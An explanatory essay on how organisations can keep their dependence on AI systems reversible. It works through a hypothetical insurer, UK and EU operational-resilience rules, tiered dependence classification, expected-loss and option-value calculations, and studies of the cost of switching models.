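# Keeping dependence on AI systems reversible

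## What it means for dependence on AI to be reversible

An organisation depends on an AI system when losing that system would stop, or seriously worsen, something that matters. The dependence is reversible if the organisation can end it, or move it to another system, within a time and at a cost it can bear. A heavy user of AI may be content and never leave, but reversibility concerns what happens if it has to. It might have to leave because the system breaks down, the answers slowly get worse, or somebody else decides that the organisation may no longer use the system.

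A November 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, found that about three quarters of financial services firms already used AI, as Shelby (2026) reports in *The AI Resilience Gap*. Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford, points out that accuracy, fairness and good supervision do not keep a firm's service running once the model behind it becomes unavailable.

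A hypothetical insurer receives 2,000 claims each working day as letters, forms and photographs. A language model extracts the policy number, the cause of the loss and the amount claimed, then proposes a decision for a member of staff to approve. The company that supplies the model is the provider, and the insurer, which uses it in its own work, is the deployer. The insurer has kept enough experienced staff to process 800 claims a day by hand. They are its fallback, the arrangement that takes over when the model is unavailable. The insurer has also decided in advance that they will handle injuries and uninhabitable homes first and broken phones last, and that it will tell customers to expect delays. This planned, slower way of running the service is its degraded mode.

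### Reversible for which failure

Exit time runs from the decision or order to leave a system until the service works acceptably without it. Exit cost covers everything the deployer has to spend, rebuild or relearn to get there. For a given kind of failure, the dependence is reversible when two conditions hold together:

- exit time ≤ the time the deployer can bear
- exit cost ≤ the cost the deployer can bear

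Whether dependence is reversible depends on the kind of failure. Suppose the insurer has decided that it can tolerate a queue of at most 10,000 unread claims. This limit is an impact tolerance, the most disruption a firm decides in advance that it can bear. British financial regulators require firms to set one for every important service. If the model goes down for an hour of an eight-hour day, 250 claims arrive, the readers deal with 100, and the other 150 wait until the afternoon, a delay nobody outside the company notices.

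Now suppose the provider permanently withdraws the model without notice. The queue grows by 1,200 claims every working day and passes the limit on the ninth. The insurer would need 60 working days to move to another provider's model, because it would have to rewrite its instructions and test the new model on thousands of old claims. By then, 72,000 claims would be waiting. With the same model and contract, the insurer's dependence is reversible for an hour's outage but irreversible for a permanent withdrawal, because the insurer can accept the degraded mode for an hour but not for three months.

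In general, if *a* claims arrive each day, the fallback handles *h* of them and the deployer can tolerate a queue of *B*, the deployer has *B* / (*a* − *h*) days to complete the exit. Here that is 10,000 / 1,200, a little over eight days. The insurer could shorten the exit or raise *h*. Contractors who read another 1,100 claims a day would slow the queue's growth to 100 a day, so 6,000 claims would be waiting after 60 days, well inside the limit. At £6 a claim the contractors would cost £396,000, so an insurer with £300,000 in reserve for such an emergency would fail the test on cost, even though it would have enough time.

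The model and the provider's terms are therefore not enough to determine whether dependence is reversible. A rival with the same model and contract, but with enough staff to read 1,900 claims a day, would keep operating through the same withdrawal. Sociologists have long treated dependence as a relation between parties. In Emerson's 1962 theory, which *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) applies to AI, one party has more power over another when the other depends more on what it controls, and less when the other has more alternatives.

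The definition also has a forerunner in the work of David Collingridge, who wrote on the social control of technology from the late 1970s. He held that a decision is easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can undo that damage quickly and cheaply. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains his reasoning. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it but cannot know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other technologies have been built around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car, which was easy to redesign in 1908, when nobody could foresee the trouble with leaded petrol. He concluded that people should prefer technologies they can correct and, as *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling) notes,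 keep several technical options open to avoid relying on any one. Our insurer would face the same problem. In its first month with the model, it could go back within a week but would have no reason to. After three years, it might have a reason to go back but no longer employ the readers it would need.

Croy objects that the ability to correct mistakes costs money, and that knowing some mistakes will happen isn't enough to justify the expense, because they may be rare or trivial. Someone has to predict roughly how bad they will be, which Collingridge thought impossible. I think Croy is right, and the definition above partly accounts for this by requiring only an exit that the deployer can bear, given a named failure, rather than the easiest exit money can buy. Croy's point also means that a deployer with no idea how an outage or a withdrawal would affect its service can't judge how much to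 spend on protection.

### Three kinds of loss

An outage is the visible kind of failure, because the model stops answering, alarms go off, and everyone agrees that something is wrong. Often the sensible response is to switch to a fallback and wait for the model to come back.

Silent degradation gives no such signal. The system keeps answering on time and in the right format while its answers get worse, perhaps because the provider has changed the underlying model or because the incoming cases have changed. Shelby describes a lender whose credit model is used on a new group of customers. The model scores every application promptly and every availability gauge stays green, but its scores become less and less accurate. This decline would not breach a tolerance that counts only minutes of downtime.

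Suppose an update by the provider makes the model misread the sum in 4 per cent of the insurer's claims, up from 1 per cent. That adds 60 errors a day. If the staff notice after 30 working days, 1,800 customers have already had the wrong decision. Returning to the earlier version might take only an hour, but that exit time is nearly useless as a guide to the damage, because it is measured from when somebody decides to leave. The harm lasts for the time it takes to notice plus the time it takes to get out, so Collingridge's definition was right, for AI, to put discovery first.

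Access withdrawal is the loss of a system that still works. It happens when a provider retires a product or closes an account, a court orders a stop, or a government forbids the use. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026), a proposal for how armed forces should build AI into command systems, adds the case of a model that runs as well as ever but isn't certified for the task. It grants that a system that stops in such cases may be safer than one that carries on, but calls it brittle if no replacement path exists. Waiting does not resolve a withdrawal, and each day of it uses up one of the eight days that the insurer's readers have gained.

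### Four abilities

To pass the test for all three kinds of loss, a deployer needs to be able to understand the system's decisions, challenge its outputs, switch to something else, and operate without it for a while. In practice, each of these abilities tends to fail when another is missing, so they are hard to acquire one at a time.

Understanding here means that people at the insurer can state what the system decides, on what grounds and with what exceptions. They need not trace the computation inside the model. Suppose staff have spent two years adjusting the model's instructions whenever a complaint came in. The model now refers certain water-damage claims to an investigator, but nobody wrote the rule down. If nobody can specify the rule, a new provider cannot reproduce it and the insurer cannot test whether the new model follows it. The insurer's own readers, working by hand in an emergency,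 will also decide those claims differently. For this reason, *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* recommends keeping escalation triggers and authorisation thresholds in a part of the system that the deployer controls, rather than solely in a vendor's prompts or hidden safety layers.

A written account of how an AI system behaves goes out of date unless people can challenge particular outputs. Contestability is the practical ability of customers and staff to have an output reviewed and overturned. When a claimant disputes a misread invoice and a reader with the authority to correct it does so, the insurer helps that customer and learns something about its model. Without a way to dispute errors, the 1,800 wrong decisions remain isolated incidents, and nobody who could order the insurer to stop using the model sees the pattern.

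But a deployer that can challenge its vendor but cannot leave has little bargaining power. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) includes this in a formal model of AI regulation, in which higher switching costs reduce the recourse a deployer gets from monitoring its vendor and so weaken the vendor's commercial reason to fix faults. This relationship is assumed in the model, not measured, though it is hard to see how it could be otherwise. The insurer may complain about the misreadings every month, but the provider has less reason to fix them if the insurer cannot leave.

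Switching takes time, and the service has to keep running in the meantime. Without another way to operate during those 60 days, the insurer might know what is wrong and have a better model under contract, yet keep using the faulty one because the alternative is to read nothing. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, warns that a malfunction or even an outage could leave adopters with no viable way forward, and could do so to whole industries at once because they share a handful of providers. The opposite problem is milder. An insurer that can work by hand but has nothing to switch to can survive the withdrawal of its model, but only by going back to its old costs for good.

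Dependence on AI can be reversible without every employee keeping every skill. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) sensibly argues that which capabilities must stay human depends on the role: people can hand over some functions with little consequence, but those whom the organisation expects to contest, supervise or recover a decision must stay able to do so.

### Lock-in, isolation and rejection

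**Lock-in** is the most closely related concept, and economists have studied it for forty years. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued, according to AcaWiki's summary, that the spread of touch typing fixed the QWERTY keyboard in its dominant position. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, gave a general model of this process, called path dependence. When each technology improves as more people adopt it, chance events can settle an economy on a path that may be inefficient and that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily change. Switching costs can lock in individual customers. Klemperer (1995), in *Competition when Consumers have Switching Costs*, wrote that a firm must then choose between a low price that wins customers and a high price that profits from customers who can no longer easily leave.

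Economists use "lock-in" to mean being kept from a better alternative, which a reference entry on path dependence hosted by FindLaw distinguishes from the broader sense in which we are all "locked in" to eating and breathing. An insurer that considers its provider the best on the market is therefore not locked in, but it would still have 72,000 unread claims if its model were withdrawn. Lock-in and withdrawal also have different remedies. Farrell and Klemperer note in *Co-ordination and Lock-in* that vendors compete for future captive customers with introductory offers and price wars, and that this can adequately replace ordinary competition. A generous discount in the first year may compensate a customer for high prices in the fifth, but it doesn't help a customer whose model has disappeared.

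Sources disagree about how hard it is for users to switch AI providers or stop using AI. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites figures from an industry source in which only 11 per cent of enterprise teams changed model provider within a year, while 66 per cent moved to a newer model from a vendor they already had. Lock-in could explain these figures, but so could satisfaction. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that dependence on AI infrastructure is easier to reverse than dependence on business software, since several providers offer comparable models and a firm's own code is portable. For example, the start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to the Chinese company DeepSeek's model, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). The same paper lists things that are harder to move, including accumulated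 conversation history, links to other applications, and test suites that firms have tuned to one model's behaviour. Portable code also does not restore skills that users have lost. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, treats this loss as a switching cost of leaving AI that grows the longer users have relied on it.

**Isolation** means owning the whole supply of AI. Suppose the insurer buys its own machines and runs an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters. No provider can then cut off its access to that model. But if the insurer dismisses the staff who read its claims, a fire in the machine room would stop claims processing, just as a cancelled contract would have, and the model can still misread invoices for a month without anyone noticing. Similarly, a country that builds a national model and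 closes its paper offices no longer depends on a foreign provider, but it still depends on AI.

Complete ownership is also very hard to achieve. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) traces the dependence back through cloud contracts and developer tools to chips, and notes that several nominally separate models may all run on the same cloud or the same supplier's processors. Armed forces have more reason than most to want independence, but *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* considers ending their commercial dependence probably unrealistic and aims for models that the user can replace.

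**Rejection** avoids the problem by forgoing the benefit. An insurer that never adopts the model loses nothing when the model fails, but it has to pay people to read the 1,200 claims a day that its present readers can't handle. At the contractors' price, that comes to £7,200 a working day, or £1.8 million over a year of 250 working days, though the insurer saves the provider's fee. With reversible dependence, the insurer keeps most of the benefit and pays to maintain a way to stop using the model. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* describes a similar aim, which it calls "governable dependence", and cites research in which handing mental work to a tool improves performance and people do best to calibrate their reliance on it.

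### The right to leave and the ability to leave

Suppose the insurer's contract allows it to terminate at any time. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* why a nominal right to withdraw does not establish "whether delegation remains reversible in practice". Their paper is a conceptual analysis of how failures involving AI might grow into catastrophes, and it contains no measurements. They accept that people can often switch a computer off, but argue that an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system and still find it harder and harder to use them, because it has no workable alternative. They apply the same reasoning to gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over whole societies.

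Sienicki and Sienicki say the capacity to intervene depends on six things: whether people can locate the process that has gone wrong, whether they can observe what it is doing, whether they can isolate the components involved, whether they have the authority to act, how far important functions rely on the system, and whether an independent fallback exists. A termination clause provides only the authority to act. The paper doesn't weight the six factors, so they can be used as a checklist but not combined into a score.

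The fallback is the part of reversibility most likely to exist on paper but not in practice. Shelby calls a fallback fictional when the organisation has dismantled the manual process that the AI replaced, or let it deteriorate, even if the official register still lists it. In one of his examples, a firm replaces its rule-based payment-monitoring software with a machine-learning model and then retires the old software. A supervisor who approves the new model's outputs is still formally in charge of it, but may have nothing to replace it with.

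Legal rights do help when they give the user more time to switch. If the contract required the provider to give a month's notice of withdrawal, the insurer's model would keep working for 22 of the 60 working days the move takes. The insurer would need contractors for only the remaining 38, and their bill would fall from £396,000 to £250,800, which its £300,000 reserve would cover. If it could not find contractors, it would still have 45,600 unread claims, even with the month's notice.

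## Finding the dependences and deciding what protection each is worth

The insurer knows it depends on the model that reads its claims, because it chose that model and pays for it. It may know much less about the other models it relies on. A software update may have added a speech model that routes calls, the fraud software may score claims with a language model, and staff may have spent the past year drafting letters in a public chatbot. The consultancy Control Risks uses the term "silent dependency" for reliance that builds up through everyday use without anyone deciding on it.

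To find these dependences, a deployer lists the services that matter and traces every AI component in each. It then sets an impact tolerance for each service and classifies the components by how much harm their loss would cause and what could replace them. Financial regulators in Britain and the European Union already require most of this work for technology in general. Shelby points out that the same rules cover AI that supports a regulated service, although firms often check a model for fairness and accuracy without identifying the service it supports.

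### From the service to the model

The list starts with services because an inventory of AI tools shows what a firm uses but not what its customers would miss. The main guidance for British banks and insurers is the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience impact tolerances for important business services*. It defines an important business service as one that delivers a specific outcome to an identifiable user outside the firm, and whose disruption could threaten the firm's soundness, its policyholders or financial stability. Paying home insurance claims could qualify. "Home insurance" is too broad, and payroll doesn't count by itself because no one outside the firm uses it. But an internal activity belongs on the map if an important service can't run without it. For example, if the insurer can't pay a claim without a fraud score, the fraud model is part of the claims service,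 even though customers never see the score.

The other main British rulebook, the FCA's *SYSC 15A Operational resilience*, comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). It requires firms to document the people, processes, technology, facilities and information behind each important service. A practical way to do this for AI is to follow one claim from the letterbox to the payment and ask at every step what reads, scores, sorts or writes, and who supplies it. For our insurer, the result might look like this:

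| Component | How it arrived | If it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Claims reader | Bought from provider A | Staff read 800 claims a day and the rest wait |
| Fraud score | Inside bought software that runs on provider A's model | A person must check each claim before payment |
| Call routing | Added by a software update, vendor's own model | Callers take longer to reach the right person |
| Letter drafting | Staff use provider A's public chatbot | Staff write the letters themselves |

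The insurer thought it depended on provider A in one place, but it does so in three. It could find the fraud software's link only by asking the vendor which model the product uses, where that model runs, and what the product does when the model fails to respond. The FCA expects firms to understand a supplier's arrangements well enough to do their own mapping. The Prudential Regulation Authority adds that firms should know where their suppliers rely on further suppliers, though it doesn't require every supplier to provide its own map. According to City AM's *FCA tightens cyber reporting rules as UK firms face rising risk*, over 40 per cent of the cyber incidents that firms reported to the FCA in 2025 involved a third party. The figure covers cyber incidents in general, so it doesn't show how often AI suppliers fail, but it suggests that a map covering only the firm's own systems leaves out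 much of the risk.

The chatbot is harder to find because the insurer has no contract for it. Gulf News' *The real AI risk for UAE firms may be losing access*, an opinion piece, recommends that firms include this "shadow AI" in the inventory and score every use on cost, risk, effect on compliance, and how well it would hold up if its provider disappeared. It also helps to record what each component can change. An error in a summary may go no further than the person who reads it, but a fraud model that can block payments will affect customers before anyone checks its decisions.

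The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, larger insurers and other financial firms to identify and classify the business functions that rely on information technology, and to review the classification at least once a year. They must also document the processes that depend on outside providers and keep a register of all their contracts for outside IT services. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets standard templates for the register. Firms must mark the contracts that support a "critical or important function", meaning one whose disruption would materially harm the firm's finances, the continuity of its services or its compliance with its licence.

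Some of DORA's most useful requirements apply before a firm signs anything. It must check whether the contract would support a critical or important function, whether the provider is "not easily substitutable", and whether the firm would end up with several such contracts with the same provider or closely connected ones. It must then weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives. This is the cheapest moment to ask, because the insurer hasn't yet rewritten its work around the model. (DORA also requires exit strategies for these functions, which belong to the preparation for changing providers.)

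British regulators are extending their own reporting in a similar direction. Mondaq's *Operational Resilience* explains that rules taking effect on 18 March 2027 will cover third-party arrangements beyond traditional outsourcing, including services that a firm could have performed itself. But a register of suppliers would miss staff who paste letters into a free chatbot, so the insurer still has to follow the claim.

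### How much disruption is too much

British regulators differ on whose harm an impact tolerance should limit. The Prudential Regulation Authority defines it as the point at which disruption would endanger the firm, its policyholders or, for some firms, financial stability. The FCA (2021) adds "intolerable harm" to clients, which Financial Reporter's *FCA issues final set of rules to improve operational resilience* explains as harm from which customers cannot easily recover. In one of the Prudential Regulation Authority's examples, a firm that holds securities for fund managers starts to harm its customers after six hours of disruption and to endanger itself after eight, so it meets both regulators' limits if it can recover within six hours.

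A firm can find the limit by imagining the service unavailable for a day, judging the harm, and lengthening the disruption until the harm becomes unacceptable. Among the insurer's customers, a family in a hotel after a burst pipe may run out of money within days, while the owner of a broken phone can wait weeks. So the queue limit of 10,000 unread claims is too crude on its own. It would also fail the British rules, which require every tolerance to include a length of time. The insurer could add that nobody injured or homeless may wait more than two working days for a decision.

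The tolerance has to hold at peak times as well. If a storm brings 5,000 claims a day instead of 2,000, and the readers still manage 800, the queue grows by 4,200 a day and reaches the limit after 2.4 working days. At the usual volume, it would take a little over eight.

The Prudential Regulation Authority tells firms to assume that a disruption will happen when they set a tolerance for it, and to ignore its cause and probability. This is sensible because an outage harms customers equally whether such outages are rare or common. A firm that could argue from probability would also be tempted to set a generous tolerance because it expected never to need it. Probability matters only when the firm decides how much to spend on protection, and mixing the two decisions makes both harder.

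Limits on time and volume miss silent degradation, so Shelby proposes that tolerances also cover correctness, and that firms decide in advance how far a model can deteriorate before it counts as failed. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority already states that a service which keeps running without sufficient integrity is outside its tolerance, so the gap in the rules is narrower than Shelby suggests. But the guidance doesn't specify how many wrong answers a model may give.

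The insurer can work out this number the same way it worked out its queue limit. Suppose it decides it could find and correct at most 600 additional wrong decisions before customers suffered lasting harm. The faulty update described earlier adds 60 errors a day, which leaves ten working days to notice the problem and stop using the model. If returning to the earlier version takes an hour, the insurer has almost all of that time to notice the problem. It should also decide beforehand whether to suspend the service if errors reach the limit, since the regulators accept that continuing a service can do more harm than stopping it.

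### Shelby's tiers

With the map and the tolerances in hand, the deployer can decide which dependences deserve attention. Shelby's AI Resilience Framework, published in July 2026, sorts them on two axes. Criticality is how much the component contributes to an important service, and how badly its failure would use up that service's tolerance. The other axis is substitutability, which has three classes:

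- A dependence is **substitutable** if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and in acceptable time.
- It is **degradable** if the service could fall back on a reduced or non-AI method, such as manual work or a fixed set of rules, and stay within its tolerance.
- It is **irreducible** if no workable fallback exists, so that losing the component means losing the service.

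Combining the axes gives four tiers.

| Tier | Dependence | Treatment that Shelby recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High criticality, irreducible | Seek assurance from the provider, plan for exit and continuity, inform the board, and work to make the component replaceable |
| 2 | High criticality, degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for running without the AI and rehearse the fallback regularly |
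| 3 | Low criticality, irreducible | Contain and monitor it, in case critical services start to rely on it |
| 4 | Low criticality, substitutable | Apply ordinary monitoring and change control |

In one of Shelby's three examples, a language model answers customers' first questions. The service matters a great deal, but the firm still has a contact centre with enough staff to take the calls, so the dependence is degradable and belongs in Tier 2. The danger comes later, when the assistant works well and somebody proposes cutting spending on the contact centre. Each cut moves the dependence towards Tier 1, even though the assistant hasn't changed. A firm that classifies the assistant only when it buys it won't notice this shift.

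The firm mentioned earlier that retired its rule-based payment monitoring now has no method except the model, so the dependence is irreducible and sits in Tier 1. If the model drifts, it may let suspicious payments through or block legitimate ones without an outage. Shelby would have the firm watch for drift and consider maintaining a set of fallback rules. The firm could also decide to accept the exposure, but the classification means someone has to make that decision openly.

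Shelby's remaining example is a single provider whose model runs the customer assistant, several internal tools and the analysis of new customers' documents. Each use might look tolerable on its own, but they would all fail together. Shelby therefore adds up a provider's uses across services and treats the total as an exposure in its own right. (Regulators face the same problem across whole sectors, and a single firm can't see that from the inside.)

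The total also matters because fallback plans draw on the same people. Suppose the insurer's 40 readers each handle 20 claims a day, and its plan for losing the fraud score needs 15 of them to check payments by hand. If provider A fails, the insurer needs both plans at once. That leaves 25 readers to handle 500 claims a day, so the insurer reaches its limit of 10,000 after 6.7 working days instead of 8.3. Each plan looks sound on its own. The FCA's guidance asks firms to consider disruptions to several services that share resources.

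One weakness of the framework is that the same component can belong in different tiers depending on how it is lost. Our insurer can cope with a short outage of its claims reader but not a permanent withdrawal, so the claims reader is in Tier 2 for an outage and Tier 1 for a withdrawal. A deployer should record a tier for each kind of loss and use the most serious one to decide where to look first.

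Shelby acknowledges several other limits. The classification is qualitative, and he would like a numerical score for the time and effort of replacing a component. Without one, two competent people could disagree about what "acceptable effort" means and put the same model in different tiers. They could use the exit time and exit cost defined earlier to settle the disagreement. The three examples are stylised, and Shelby reports no trial of the framework in a real firm, so we don't know whether it leads to better decisions. He also wrote it for British and European finance. A hospital or a local council could borrow the tiers, but may have to draw up its list of services and its tolerances without a regulator's definitions to start from.

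### What a fallback is worth

The tiers tell the insurer where it is exposed, not how much to spend. For that it can start with the expected-loss rule, under which a fallback is worth having if

yearly cost of the fallback < yearly probability of the loss × damage the fallback avoids.

Suppose the insurer could pay £45,000 a year to keep a second provider's model tested on the insurer's old claims and ready for use. If its current model were suddenly withdrawn, the insurer could switch in 5 working days instead of 60, and the queue would reach 6,000 claims instead of 72,000. If the long queue would cost £1.6 million in compensation, overtime and lost customers, and the short one £100,000, the second model would save £1.5 million. It is worth paying for if the yearly probability of a sudden withdrawal is above 3 per cent.

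Nobody can estimate that probability precisely, but the insurer only has to judge whether it is above or below 3 per cent. An estimate of zero would be hard to defend. According to Gulf News, the US government ordered Anthropic in mid-June 2026 to restrict its Fable 5 model to US citizens. Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality, so it withdrew the model for everyone. One event doesn't establish a yearly rate, but it shows that a customer can lose a working model through a dispute it has no part in.

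How much damage a fallback prevents depends on what else would fail at the same time. Suppose the insurer puts the yearly probability of a withdrawal at 5 per cent, which makes the second model worth £75,000 a year. It then learns that the two providers rent machines from the same cloud company, and that two of those five percentage points come from events that would remove both models. The protection is now worth 3 per cent of £1.5 million, or £45,000 a year, which is the same as its cost.

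Protections also overlap. Once the second model is in place, only £100,000 of damage remains from the failures it covers, so at 3 per cent any additional protection against them is worth at most £3,000 a year. An insurer that compared every possible fallback with the full £1.6 million would buy the same protection several times.

The rule has two limits. It treats a 1 per cent chance each year of losing £50 million as equivalent to losing £500,000 every year, but a firm with £20 million in capital would not survive the larger loss. And a firm that counts only its own losses leaves out the harm to customers, who have no say in what it spends on protection, which is one reason for regulators to impose tolerances. A British firm must stay within its tolerance in any severe but plausible disruption, and it can't excuse a breach by showing that a fallback failed the expected-loss test. For an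 important service, it can use the rule to choose among adequate protections and decide whether to go beyond the minimum.

### The value of deciding later

The insurer can cancel its standby contract this year and sign another next year. Closing the department that reads claims by hand is harder to reverse, because the experienced staff will leave and the insurer would have to recruit and train new ones. When a decision is this hard to undo, being able to postpone it is itself valuable. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, called this quasi-option value, and Henry (1974) reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Arrow and Fisher wrote about developing natural land, but the argument applies equally to a claims department.

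Imagine two periods and count money in units of £100,000. Dismantling the manual process saves 2 in each period. With probability *p*, the insurer discovers at the start of the second period that it needs the process after all, and if it has dismantled it, it must pay 15 to rebuild it and loses that period's saving. It can choose among three policies:

| Policy | If no need arises | If the need arises | Expected value |
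|---|---|---|---|
| Dismantle now | 4 | −13 | 4 − 17*p* |
| Keep for ever | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep for one period, then decide | 2 | 0 | 2 − 2*p* |

A manager who compares dismantling the process now with keeping it for ever will dismantle it if 4 − 17*p* is above zero, that is, if *p* is below 4/17 (23.5 per cent). But the insurer could also keep the process for one period, see whether the need arises, and dismantle it only if it doesn't. Dismantling now beats this policy only if 4 − 17*p* is greater than 2 − 2*p*, that is, if *p* is below 2/15 (13.3 per cent).

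The manager's comparison gives the wrong answer when *p* is between 13.3 and 23.5 per cent. At 20 per cent, for instance, waiting is worth 1.6, dismantling the process now is worth 0.6, and keeping it for ever is worth 0. The manager compares only the last two and so favours closure. The manager has credited immediate closure with two periods of savings, although an insurer that waits can still collect the second period's saving if no need arises. Waiting costs only the first period's saving of 2, and it avoids a bill of 15 with probability *p*.

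That is also the expected-loss rule applied one period at a time, in which the insurer pays 2 now if *p* × 15 is more than 2. An insurer that used this rule to review its manual process every year would make the right decision in this example. It would make the wrong one if it approved a closure because of several years' savings and treated keeping the process permanently as the only alternative.

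Quasi-option value comes from what the insurer learns while it waits. At 20 per cent, keeping the process through the first period is worth 1.6 if the insurer can see whether the need has arisen before it decides again. If it had to fix its plans for both periods today, keeping the process would be worth nothing, because its best plan would be to keep it for ever. The difference, 1.6, is the quasi-option value. An insurer that pays for its readers for another year without trying to find out how reliable its model is, or what its provider plans to do, may bear the cost of waiting and get little of the benefit.

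The process also has to work when the insurer needs it. Suppose the readers have had so little practice that they have only an even chance of being able to take over, and the insurer must pay the full 15 if they can't. In that case, waiting saves an expected 7.5 when the need arises, and dismantling at once is better whenever *p* is below 26.7 per cent. A neglected fallback may therefore not be worth keeping even where a working one would be.

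The argument for waiting can also be abused. An insurer that postpones the decision for ten periods gives up savings of 20, which is more than the cost of rebuilding. If years pass without trouble and the evidence suggests that the insurer is becoming less likely to need the process, at some point it should dismantle the process and accept the risk.

### Why not treat AI like electricity?

Modern societies depend on electricity. No city could return to gas lamps and steam engines quickly enough to avoid serious harm, hardly anyone pays to keep that option open, and people are far better off as a result. If this dependence is acceptable, it isn't obvious why anyone should pay to keep dependence on AI reversible.

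The objection is partly right, and regulators accept a version of it. The Prudential Regulation Authority recognises that some firms couldn't stay within their tolerances without power, transport or telecommunications, and considers it disproportionate to demand resilience to the most extreme scenarios. It makes no such general allowance for outside suppliers. The FCA lists the loss of a critical third-party service among the scenarios firms should consider in their tests.

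Electricity has several features that make it safe to depend on. A hospital can't do without electricity, but it doesn't need any particular power station. All stations supply the same power, and the grid can usually make up for the loss of one without the hospital changing anything. When the power fails, everyone knows immediately. Most cuts are short, and the hospital has its own generator for functions that can't wait. Suppliers in many countries also need a lawful reason to disconnect a customer.

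Electricity has also been in use for more than a century, so another year of waiting would reveal almost nothing about whether adopting it was a good idea. The quasi-option value of keeping gas lamps is therefore close to zero. A blackout of several weeks would be a catastrophe, but living without electricity would do more damage than the blackouts it would prevent.

Many uses of AI lack these features today. The insurer needs 60 working days to replace one model with another, its model can give wrong answers for a month without triggering an alarm, and a foreign government can remove it overnight. The models, their prices and the laws that govern them also change from year to year, so a deployer can still learn a good deal by waiting. This could change if models became interchangeable and their errors easy to detect, and for some tasks it already has. For example, many products can read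 a typed policy number, a misread number usually fails to match the customer register, and any clerk can type in the correct one, so the insurer can close its typing pool for good. It should be much slower to dismiss the people who know which water-damage claims need an investigator, because a wrong referral looks like a right one and no other supplier's model follows the same unwritten rule.

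## Preparing to change providers

The insurer expects to switch models in 5 working days instead of 60 if it keeps a second provider's model tested and ready. Whether it can switch that quickly depends on how much of its work is specific to the first model. A programmer can change the model name in the code in a minute, but rebuilding two years of undocumented adjustments for water-damage claims could take months.

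*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) measured how much code developers changed when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retired a model that their open-source applications used. Kim found 3,933 such changes on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and grouped them by how the application used the model. The file and line counts are medians.

| How the application uses the model | Share of changes | Files changed | Lines added |
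|---|---|---|---|
| Sends it prompts only | 78% | 2 | 6 |
| Lets it act through software tools | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| Searches stored documents for it | 8% | 7 | 155 |
| Gives it extra training (fine-tuning) | 2% | 14 | 693 |

The figures leave out the time spent on testing and retraining, and the last row is based on only 62 changes. In a smaller sample that people checked by hand, the three heavier kinds needed between 224 and 411 lines. The gap between prompts and the other three kinds is therefore more reliable than the order of those three.

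### The interface and the prompts

The interface, the format in which a program sends requests and receives answers, is the easiest layer to move. It gets harder when developers scatter the model's name and settings through their code. In Kim's data, 94 per cent of the changes involved editing program code, not just a configuration file. Changing the model's name isn't always enough, because some replacement models reject settings that the old one accepted. The insurer can make this layer portable by keeping the name and settings in one file and sending every request through a gateway, software that passes each request to whichever model the deployer has chosen.

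Having a gateway doesn't make developers switch on time. Kim estimates that developers made 82 per cent of genuine changes after the model's shutdown date, and those who already had a gateway or something similar were about as late as the rest. Not all of these applications had broken, as people who checked a sample classed only 40 per cent of the late changes as repairs. Kim also concludes that an existing gateway makes the change smaller, but the median change added 20 lines in applications with a gateway and 8 in those without, perhaps because applications with gateways are larger.

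Some applications hid the failure from their users. One kept identifying every animal as a golden retriever because its code gave that default answer whenever the model returned an error. The insurer's code should raise an alarm instead.

Prompts, the written instructions that accompany each request, are ordinary text, so the insurer can copy them anywhere, but another model may follow them differently. Tursio, a company whose software turns business questions into database queries, had prompts that passed all its tests on OpenAI's GPT-4-32k. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same prompts passed 98 per cent of the tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3 per cent on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed explicit instructions more closely but inferred less, so it could fail to sort results by date when a question mentioned the last three months. Once Tursio had spelled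 out such rules, GPT-4.1 passed every test. At the insurer, a 2 per cent failure rate would affect 40 claims a day.

*PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines the loss from changing models as the difference between the new model's score with the old model's prompt and its score with the best prompt for it. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, OpenAI's o3 scored 92.27 per cent with GPT-4o's prompt and 98.37 per cent with its own, a loss of 6.1 points. GPT-4o itself had scored 91.1 per cent, so a deployer who moved to o3 and kept the same prompt would still have gained slightly. On MBPP, another set of programming tasks, the same move lowered the score from 79.8 to 77.9 per cent.

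In other experiments, the effects were small on average but varied a great deal from case to case. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), prompts optimised for one model lowered other models' accuracy on a language test by 1.4 per cent on average, but changed roughly one answer in ten. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested models on chess puzzles using prompts optimised for other models. Scores rose in 31 of the 49 combinations and fell in 16. The prompt that most improved its own model's score lowered the scores of five others.

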